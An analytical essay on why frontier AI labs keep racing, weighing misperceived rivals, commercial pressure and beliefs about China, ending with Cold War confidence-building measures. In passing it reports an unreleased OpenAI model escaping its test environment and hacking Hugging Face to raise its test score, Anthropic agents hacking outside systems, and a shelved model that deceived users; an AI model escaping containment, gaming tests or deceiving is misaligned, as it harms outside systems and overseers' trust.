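Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 2023. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* summarised its central promise as never to train a system unless the company could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. The policy included exceptions that depended on what rivals did. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. By late 2024, Anthropic had added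 that it might lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

Early in 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development, with the unanimous approval of its board. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

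Anthropic now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. According to TIME, it will delay development if its leaders think both that Anthropic leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. If they overrate a competitor's next model, they will conclude that Anthropic is not in the lead and that the promise to delay does not apply. If they underrate a competitor's safety work, they will think they have matched it when they have not.

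Kaplan's remark does not look like a misperception, since competitors were moving fast and he was describing their conduct rather than their wishes. He did not address how they would have behaved if Anthropic had offered to keep its pledge provided they made one too. Some of them had recently expressed an interest in slowing down. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* connected the change to remarks by the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

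### The calls to slow down in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said a "slightly slower pace" might be good so that society could adjust. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reported that Dario Amodei agreed. That week, Sam Altman was meeting Middle Eastern investors about a very large funding round.

By mid-July, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published detailed proposals in the space of five weeks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found their diagnoses the same and their remedies remarkably similar. At the end of the month, employees released a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", initially with 1,134 names. The signatories wanted the government to make sure a slowdown would be possible later, but did not ask for one immediately, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way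 to slow AI*. Days before the petition, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to get a higher score on an internal test.

OpenAI and Anthropic then each paused some training before their leaders called for a general slowdown. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused some training by 2 September, after its agents hacked outside systems.

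In September, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly agreed on the need for restraint. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Altman told staff that he might seek a voluntary pause with rival labs, though agreement would be hard to reach, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei then committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. He argued that limiting the speed of progress would require the whole industry and eventually other countries.

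ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that within days Altman and Elon Musk had endorsed slowing down, and Axios later listed Hassabis among the supporters. Altman also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules to act on safety. Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

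On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

On 30 November both companies went further. Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would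 check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

### Whether the leaders misjudged each other's wishes

One explanation for this sequence is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately want something but wrongly believe that the others do not. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) documented a case among young married men in Saudi Arabia. Most of the men surveyed supported women's right to work outside the home, but most also underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told a random half the true figure, and those men were about nine percentage points more likely than the rest to sign their wives up for a job-matching service.

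If AI leaders were in this position, each would have wanted restraint while thinking that the others wanted to race. One would then expect them to have been surprised to learn that the others wanted restraint too, and to have slowed down together soon afterwards without waiting for a law.

The record doesn't fit well with the idea that lab leaders misperceived their rivals' intentions, mainly because they had long been telling one another that they favoured a slower pace. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a public statement in 2023 that AI posed a risk of extinction. OpenAI later raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down at some point in *AI progress and recommendations*. Hassabis and Amodei then said much the same at Davos, eight months before the September agreement. Everyone running a frontier lab must have known that their rivals at least claimed to favour slowing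 down.

Lab leaders may have heard the claims and doubted them. In a trust dilemma where restraint makes sense only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back, a speech at Davos might raise a leader's estimate from 0.5 to 0.6 without changing what the leader does. That would still be a misperception if the rival was sincere, but by Fearon's argument the leader had little reason to believe a statement that an insincere rival could have made just as easily.

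Events after September are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the leaders only needed to discover that they agreed. In October Altman told an internal meeting that OpenAI could not give up its competitive edge while waiting for everyone to coordinate, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), a Chinese article relaying a report in The Information. By then he knew what Amodei, Hassabis and Musk had said. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were trying to set up a common standards body, but they disagreed about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. By early December the labs had proposed limits on speed but had not announced any that bound them jointly.

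There are innocent reasons for the delay. Three months is a short time to negotiate, and Amodei warns that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. But Zuckerberg's refusal to join a slowdown is enough to explain the delay, even if no lab leader has misread a rival. When a well-funded competitor openly refuses, the others are right to expect him not to join. Fear of Chinese developers has the same effect on American leaders, whether or not it is justified.

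Altman and Brockman also had mixed feelings about restraint. In OpenAI's November proposal, they wrote that "competition drives progress", gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. People who believe that want some parts of the race to slow down, but they do not secretly wish it would stop.

Pluralistic ignorance may be more common among employees, who have fewer chances than chief executives to hear what people at other companies think. Through the petition, more than a thousand of them learned that others shared their concerns, but it is not evidence of what they had previously believed about one another. Signers may also be unusually worried.

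No published survey appears to have asked lab employees what they think people at other labs want. The closest is *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett and colleagues, 2023), which asked 51 experts, some of them at leading labs, what such labs should do. To detect pluralistic ignorance, a survey would need to ask employees whether they would accept a slower pace if other labs did too, and what share of people at each other lab they think would say yes. If 80% of the staff at each of two labs said yes, but each group guessed 40% for the other, sharing the results could quickly correct the misperception. Employees might not answer candidly if they thought their managers would see their answers.

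### Whether the leaders meant what they said

A harsher reading is that the calls to slow down committed the speakers to nothing, or that the leaders wanted rules that would favour their own companies. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". On this reading, the leaders would ask for rules that hurt competitors more than themselves, and would make no sacrifices until a law forced everyone to. The Associated Press noted in the September article carried by ABC News that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time.

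The leaders' proposals tend to suit them. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) lists those they made in July. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded standards body. Amodei wanted tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model. Companies with the best models have the most to lose from distillation. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone, argued for open models that anyone can download. Amodei said openly that one attraction of slowing down together is that labs could do their safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A joint slowdown would also help whichever lab is ahead stay there.

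Financial interests can also shape public statements. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*, both men softened their warnings about job losses in May 2026 as they prepared to sell shares to the public. They may simply have changed their minds, since both admitted that they had been wrong. In September they also warned investors that their products might escape human control, which would be odd timing if share sales governed what they said.

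The prediction that the labs would do nothing expensive has failed. Both companies restrained themselves before any law required it, although each act might also have had a commercial motive:

| What the company did in 2026 | What it gave up | A commercial motive for the same act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training (August) | Two weeks of training on models meant for release, and for longer its largest planned run | Chips were scarce, and a safety pause can hide a disappointing result |
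| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | An October release | Customers may not want a model that deceives them |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining (November) | At least six weeks on its next model | Regulators and cautious customers may reward it |

The suspicion about August comes from online commenters quoted by Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. One of them wondered whether safety would become the standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly, since outsiders can't easily tell the difference. The point about chips also has some support. Siddiqui reports that in September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. But OpenAI also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing power needed for whatever it monitors, which is a strange choice for a company short of chips.

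Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay in starting its next model would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Smaller experiments and work at other labs continue during the delay. This makes the delay a weak safety measure, but it can still be a fairly good signal of the company's intentions, since a company that cared only about winning would not want to start its next model six weeks late.

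According to Huxiu, Altman privately told his staff in October that he favoured an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites, and that he opposed letting one company get far enough ahead to stop the others. The account comes from two unnamed people, and he must have known that the remarks could leak. But they are close to what he says in public, which suggests that he really did want common rules and intend to compete until they existed.

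### Whether money is enough to explain the racing

A simpler explanation is that AI companies hurry because delay loses them sales, whatever they believe about anyone's intentions. Liu reports that by the end of July 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, or $1.25 billion a week. If a new model would raise that by a tenth, each week of delay would cost $125 million in sales, and six weeks would cost $750 million. This calculation doesn't involve rivals, so hurrying for this reason isn't racing in the strict sense.

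Restraint costs a lab more revenue when it has competitors, because customers can leave. A software firm that pays for access to one company's model can often switch to another's with little trouble. If enough customers would switch, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a chief executive who trusts everything a rival says still has reason to release first.

Investors can create the same pressure in a company that is losing money. OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, so it depended on investors to put in more money. According to Liu, some shareholders were disappointed with the growth because Anthropic's was so much faster. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion. An executive in Altman's position can feel hurried by Amodei without misjudging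 him, because his own investors compare the two companies.

Planned share sales add to the pressure to keep up with rivals. A company that is about to go public wants to have one of the best models when investors set its price, and a promise in its prospectus to fall behind could put them off. In September, the Associated Press described both companies as racing toward potentially record-breaking offerings, though OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while its safety work continued.

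The leaders accept much of this. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real", and OpenAI says its September pause in training and testing its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost". Both statements make the speaker look good for resisting the pressure, but they are consistent with the accounts and with what Microsoft's managers said openly in 2023 about taking search revenue from Google.

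Commercial motives are a weaker explanation for why the labs held back at all when no law required it. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and he offers what he calls a "race to the top" as a counterweight. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, but it describes how rivals could make each other more careful for purely commercial reasons.

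Commercial pressure and misperception can also combine. Investors may wrongly believe that a competitor is about to pull ahead, and a chief executive who knows better may still have to hurry to keep their support. The investors' false belief would then speed up the race without appearing in any lab leader's emails.

A lab's response to a rival's pause can help show why it was racing. A lab that raced only out of fear should ease off, while one that raced for customers should see an opening and press on. OpenAI announced its training pause on 18 August, and about two weeks later Anthropic had also paused some training. Anthropic's pause fits the fear explanation, but it had just had security incidents of its own and might have paused anyway. A cleaner test would need a lab that had no incidents and knew that its rival's pause was genuine.

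## American developers' beliefs about China

Most leaders of American labs say that even if every American lab trusted the others, they could not slow down for long, because China would catch up. Their beliefs about China therefore limit how cautious they think they can be. Some of these beliefs are about how good Chinese models are, and others are about what Chinese developers and the Chinese government want.

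### What the leaders have said

In September 2026, Dario Amodei argued that AI companies in democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons. Amodei thinks the Chinese projects would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that even if they kept control of their AI, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

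Dario Amodei was more pessimistic in early 2025, when he told ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, that it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down. Soon afterwards, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he found it hard to imagine either country slowing significantly, but said strong evidence of danger might make some cooperation possible. By September 2026 he thought AI had become dangerous enough to slow down, and the last step of his plan was to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

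In 2017, Sam Altman warned American spy agencies about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) quotes a newspaper article in which he predicted that China would spy on its citizens and build new cyberweapons if it led in AI. Lab leaders seldom openly connect a particular release to China, but in August 2025 Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had released models for anyone to download partly because the world would otherwise have built mostly on Chinese ones.

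Demis Hassabis has sounded calmer. In January 2026 he told CNBC that Chinese models might be only months behind, but that Chinese companies had not yet shown they could invent something beyond the frontier. Elon Musk, who has a car factory in Shanghai, has been hopeful about China's intentions. In 2023, after meeting Chinese officials, he said China was interested in international rules for AI. In January 2026 he predicted that China would far exceed the rest of the world in AI computing power.

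### How much slowing a lead allows

Under Amodei's rule, the safe amount of delay depends on the size of the lead. If the lead is seven months, a lab leader who thinks it is four will give up three months of testing, and one who thinks it is ten may slow down so much that China passes him.

Amodei also wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Most estimates of the lead are shorter than that, so his own rule forbids the delay he would like unless the lead grows or China slows down too. He is asking for both. He wants Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as expecting this to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. According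 to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, a paper by the company predicts that lead if Washington closes gaps in its chip and cloud rules and cracks down on distillation, and near-parity if it does not.

The rule assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their pace if American ones slowed down, but Anthropic's complaints give some reason to doubt this. The company says that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In July 2026 it blamed unauthorised distillation for how quickly Chinese rivals were closing the gap, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. If Anthropic is right, slower American releases would leave those rivals with less to copy.

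If American labs halved their pace while seven months ahead and Chinese developers carried on as before, the gap would close by half a month every month, and the lead would last 14 months. If half of Chinese progress came from following American models, China would slow by a quarter, and the lead would last 28 months. The newsletter essay *America First* raises this second possibility, acknowledges that it is speculation, and proposes measuring how much of each foreign release depends on American models.

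So far, competition from China has probably not been the main limit on how long American developers delay. Anthropic's six-week delay in November would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead over China. Amodei may want to save the rest for a more dangerous stage, but OpenAI and Google are closer competitors than any Chinese company, so they are a more likely reason for keeping the delay short.

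### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index of general capability. It found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In 2026 it also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this suggests that China was closer to the frontier than usual in the first half of the year.

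Reports from the autumn differ on whether China is catching up. The state-owned newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the performance gap was about 3% in October, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and the crackdown on distillation.

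The same models can be 3% apart in score and several months apart in time. A model that is 3 points behind the best score on a test is about seven months behind if that score rises by 5 points a year, but only two months behind if it rises by 18. All these estimates leave out unreleased models.

Some Chinese developers have been less confident than the Americans who warn about them. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said the gap with the United States might be widening. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years.

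American leaders are right that the best Chinese developers are months rather than years behind them. There is less evidence for the fear that China is about to take the lead, since Chinese developers have stayed behind for more than three years while both sides improved greatly.

### The surprise at DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched the performance of OpenAI's recent reasoning model, o1, and many Americans discovered that they had underrated China. Until then the United States had seemed comfortably ahead, according to LawAI, a research institute on AI law. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) quotes a report that many leading AI developers said they were surprised, as did senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. American technology shares lost $1 trillion in value, according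 to Gul.

In their alarm, many people then overestimated DeepSeek, believing it had spent only a few million dollars to match companies that were spending billions. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the few million covered only the model, that DeepSeek had also spent billions on research, and that its costs fitted a trend he already knew about. He was worried instead that a Chinese company had for the first time matched the engineering innovations of the best American labs.

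The surprise of R1 seems to have hurried OpenAI a little. On 27 January, Altman publicly called R1 impressive and said OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, four days later, although he had already promised it for about that time. If R1 did speed OpenAI up, it did so by correcting the false belief that China was far behind, which had let American labs feel less hurried.

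Other people used R1 to defend policies they already wanted. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke it, because the order had held American companies back regardless of whether China would do the same. But Trump had promised during his campaign to revoke the order, so R1 cannot have been the reason.

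### What Chinese developers say they want

American developers who think that several Chinese companies share their ambition to build AGI can cite the companies' own leaders. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal. He thought it might take two, five or ten years but would arrive within our lifetimes. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the final goal.

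Chinese developers have had much less money than American ones. Transformer contrasts the roughly $2 billion Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. DeepSeek's latest funding round, of at least $12 billion, has since weakened that contrast. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese developers are racing to make AI cheaper, to get people to use it and to put it into physical products. They have these priorities partly because they are short of chips, so their priorities might change if they had more.

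Chinese researchers also disagree about what AGI is and how to build it. Zhu Songchun, who runs an institute for general AI in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both think that AGI will need a body and have to act in the physical world. If they are right, an American lab that watches only for larger language models could miss important Chinese progress, or assume that Chinese scientists are racing to build language models when some are trying to build robots.

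### What Beijing's policy favours

Official documents give little sign that the Chinese government is racing to AGI, though they don't ignore it:

| Date | Document | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | New Generation AI Development Plan | China to become a world leader in AI by 2030 |
| April 2023 | Summary of a meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership | Attention to developing general AI and to preventing its risks |
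| August 2025 | AI+ Initiative | Use of AI throughout the economy; it does not mention AGI or superintelligence |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | An effort to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" |

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argue in a 2025 essay for The Wire China, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, that Beijing mainly wants AI to help the economy move away from cheap exports. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and they found no sign of a large state project to build it. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. The Chinese term for AGI translates more directly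 as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like a weapon, and China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity.

China could have a secret AGI programme that its five-year plans don't mention, just as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for years. But a crash programme for AGI would need an enormous number of chips in a few places, and Transformer found no concerted attempt by the Chinese government to centralise computing power. A build-up of chips could also be mistaken for such a programme. In a hypothetical scenario in AI Frontiers, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and infer that it is sprinting towards AGI, when it is only preparing a national cloud service.

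Amodei's phrase "CCP-associated projects" does not distinguish the aims of companies from those of the state. There is good reason for this, because Chinese companies must help their government when it asks. Even if DeepSeek built AGI to satisfy Liang's curiosity, the state could take it over. The phrase is more misleading as a description of the present, because it suggests that the government is directing a race that a few companies have largely chosen for themselves.

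Amodei's belief that Chinese developers are more careless is partly right. In July 2026, outside reviewers gave them lower safety grades than they gave Anthropic and OpenAI, though some Chinese companies had not answered the survey. His description of American companies as "carefully preventing" the same risks is generous, given that summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

### The charge of threat inflation

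In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the best-known case that a race with China for decisive dominance is largely an American invention. He also argues that believing in the race could make it real. He and Loke think the race to AGI is mostly between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify racing.

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, object to the idea of an AI race. They point out that AI has no finish line and that a lead rarely lasts because knowledge leaks. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1 in September 2024, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Faster American progress can therefore speed up China's progress too. Arbel and Tokson also think that talk of a race creates a security dilemma and gives labs a "convenient alibi"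 for neglecting safety.

Their argument is weakest on AI that improves itself. They expect self-improvement to bring diminishing returns, so a rival would soon catch up. Four months later, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its next generation. If each improvement makes the next one easier, even a small lead could grow into a large one.

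There is plenty of evidence that companies find it useful to describe AI as a race with China. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a Californian bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI plan. OpenAI invoked China to support every request, including looser copyright rules.

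But the leaders may sincerely hold a belief that is also useful to them, and there is little evidence of what they say about China in private. The closest is Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese project. One official later concluded that the project "was just being used as a sales pitch". If so, Altman himself was inflating the threat rather than misperceiving it.

### Whether a small chance of a large loss justifies haste

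Someone who favors developing AGI quickly can accept that China is not racing to build it now and still worry that it might start, because Chinese policy can change fast. In December 2022, the government abandoned its strict Covid controls within a few weeks, after defending them for almost three years. If Chinese leaders became convinced that AGI would determine which country dominates the world, having a plan to put AI in factories would not keep them from joining the race.

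A Chinese victory might also be so dangerous that even a small chance of it matters, but racing carries a small chance of a large loss too. Suppose that a Chinese crash programme would have a 40% chance of winning if American labs were careful and a 20% chance if they raced, and that racing adds 2 percentage points to the risk of a disaster as bad as a Chinese victory. If the probability of a crash programme is 30%, racing prevents 6 points of risk and adds 2, so it is worth it. If the probability is 5%, racing prevents only 1 point and still adds 2, so it increases the total risk. The two risks are equal when the probability of a crash programme is 10%.

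It matters a great deal whether specialists such as Sheehan are right about Beijing, even though its policy could change. It also matters how quickly America could respond to a change. China's leaders can change their aims in a week, but they would need much longer to obtain chips and build data centres. Foreign intelligence services might notice the buildup during that time, although AI Frontiers warns that they could miss a new method that needs fewer chips.

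There are also ways to prepare without rushing. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the Senate in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor America could control. Export controls and better protection against theft could preserve a lead without shortening safety tests. But these measures carry their own risk, because a very large American lead might make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. Bauschard cites a warning that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

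### Who gains from each view

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their best models, so they would gain from rules that weakened cheaper Chinese competitors. Defence contractors gain from a larger military budget for AI. Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which had a $249 million contract with the Defense Department, when he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Nvidia has the opposite incentive because it wants to sell more chips to China, and it has called export controls "misguided".

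The Chinese government and Chinese companies would also benefit if Americans stopped seeing them as a threat, since the US government would have less reason to withhold chips. These interests don't show who is right. Anthropic has accepted some cost for its position by refusing to serve majority-Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based, but a company that wanted to look patriotic to American officials might do the same.

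### How people in China read American intentions

Chinese officials mostly took Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold China back. The commerce ministry called it further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering", and an editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

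Much of this reading is accurate. Amodei says openly that he wants to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to restrict its chips and models. Rivals can compete in most things and still cooperate against a shared danger, so the two aims aren't strictly contradictory. But Amodei's plan gives Beijing little reason to cooperate. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if America also restricted China's computing power.

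The Chinese critics are less convincing when they explain Amodei's motives. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said he wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said describing AI as decisive for national security turns an ordinary company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its value. Both incentives are real, but Amodei had supported export controls for years before DeepSeek became a serious competitor. Stan also noticed that the commerce ministry treated one executive's blog post as White House policy. American leaders make a similar mistake when they treat every Chinese lab as an arm of the Communist Party.

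Export controls have influenced Chinese developers more directly than essays have. Liang said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his problem and that money never had been. A Global Times commentary, *What is behind the rise of ‘China AI threat’ narrative*, compared the controls to the West's Cold War embargo on technology for communist countries. Even Amodei has conceded that the controls may stimulate China's own chip industry, though he expected it to take ten or twenty years to catch up.

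American statements can also weaken the people in China who want more caution. At a meeting in Shanghai in summer 2025, a Chinese participant said the opening line of Trump's AI plan, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for anyone in China to argue for safety guardrails. American lab leaders who doubt that China will ever slow down may therefore be partly right because of what Americans have said.

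No published survey appears to have asked AI experts in both countries the same questions about each other's aims, though polls have compared public attitudes toward AI itself. In figures that Stanford University published in 2025, 83% of people in China thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Americans would be wrong to read this as Chinese public support for a race, because liking useful products doesn't show whether people want to beat America to AGI.

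## Confidence-building measures between states and how well they worked

American and Chinese AI developers have few ways to check what they believe about each other. Governments with nuclear weapons had the same problem, and from the 1960s they tried to reduce it with confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, notifications and inspections, which let rivals check or explain conduct without disarming. *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, by Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues, counts 303 of these measures among 125 pairs of rival states between 1945 and 2006, using a broad definition that includes border settlements and membership of international organisations.

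### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, some messages between President Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took many hours to arrive. Kennedy's advisers at one point had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted. According to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), the United States proposed a direct link that December, and a teletype line opened in August 1963. Each government only had to keep its end working and deliver messages promptly to its leader. Both governments mainly feared that one side would mistake an accident or an unexplained movement of forces for the start of an attack.

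The hotline did this job well on 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces had attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were on their way to help it. Otherwise the Soviets might have thought the United States was joining the war. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Kosygin could check what Johnson told him.

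Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action, warning of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe". Johnson answered by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. The two sides exchanged about twenty messages during the war but none in the tense weeks before it, when messages might have helped prevent it. In 1971 Henry Kissinger sent a hotline message to Moscow "to keep up the pressure" during a war between India and Pakistan. Jimmy Carter said he had used the line for the toughest message of his presidency, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

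A hotline speeds up threats as well as reassurances, and it gives a rival no new reason to believe either. It can also distract leaders from better information. Miller cites a study of the 1967 crisis which found that leaders overlooked an important meeting between diplomats because reports of it travelled more slowly than hotline messages.

Later hotlines varied widely in how much they were used. Miller reports that the line between the Indian and Pakistani foreign ministries has been described as moribund, while American and Russian officers running air operations over Syria used theirs as often as ten or twelve times a day. The officers in Syria were flying aircraft in shared airspace and had issues to settle every day.

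### Incidents at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other. Crews aimed guns at the other side's ships and shone searchlights onto their bridges, and aircraft flew low over their decks. Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer *Walker* in 1967, and a year later a Soviet bomber crashed while turning for another pass at the carrier *Essex*, killing all of the bomber's crew. A captain could have mistaken a mock attack for a real one and opened fire.

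The 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement banned mock attacks and shining searchlights at ships' bridges. It also required ships to stay out of the other side's formations and to use standard signals. Naval staff negotiated it in two nine-day sessions and left out encounters between submarines because the Americans insisted, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The Soviets wanted fixed minimum distances between ships, but the US Navy refused and was still refusing 45 years later, according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. Officers from both navies agreed to meet every year to review each other's complaints.

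*Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* (Chai, 2003) gives the usual figures: more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s, and about 40 "potentially dangerous" ones between June 1982 and June 1983. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, credited the INCSEA agreement with the decline.

The two figures may not count the same things. The real fall was larger than 60% if "potentially dangerous" is a looser category than "serious", and smaller if it is a stricter one. The book described in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea* lists just over 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies from 1972 to 2016, or about seven a year, far below Lehman's figure for a single year.

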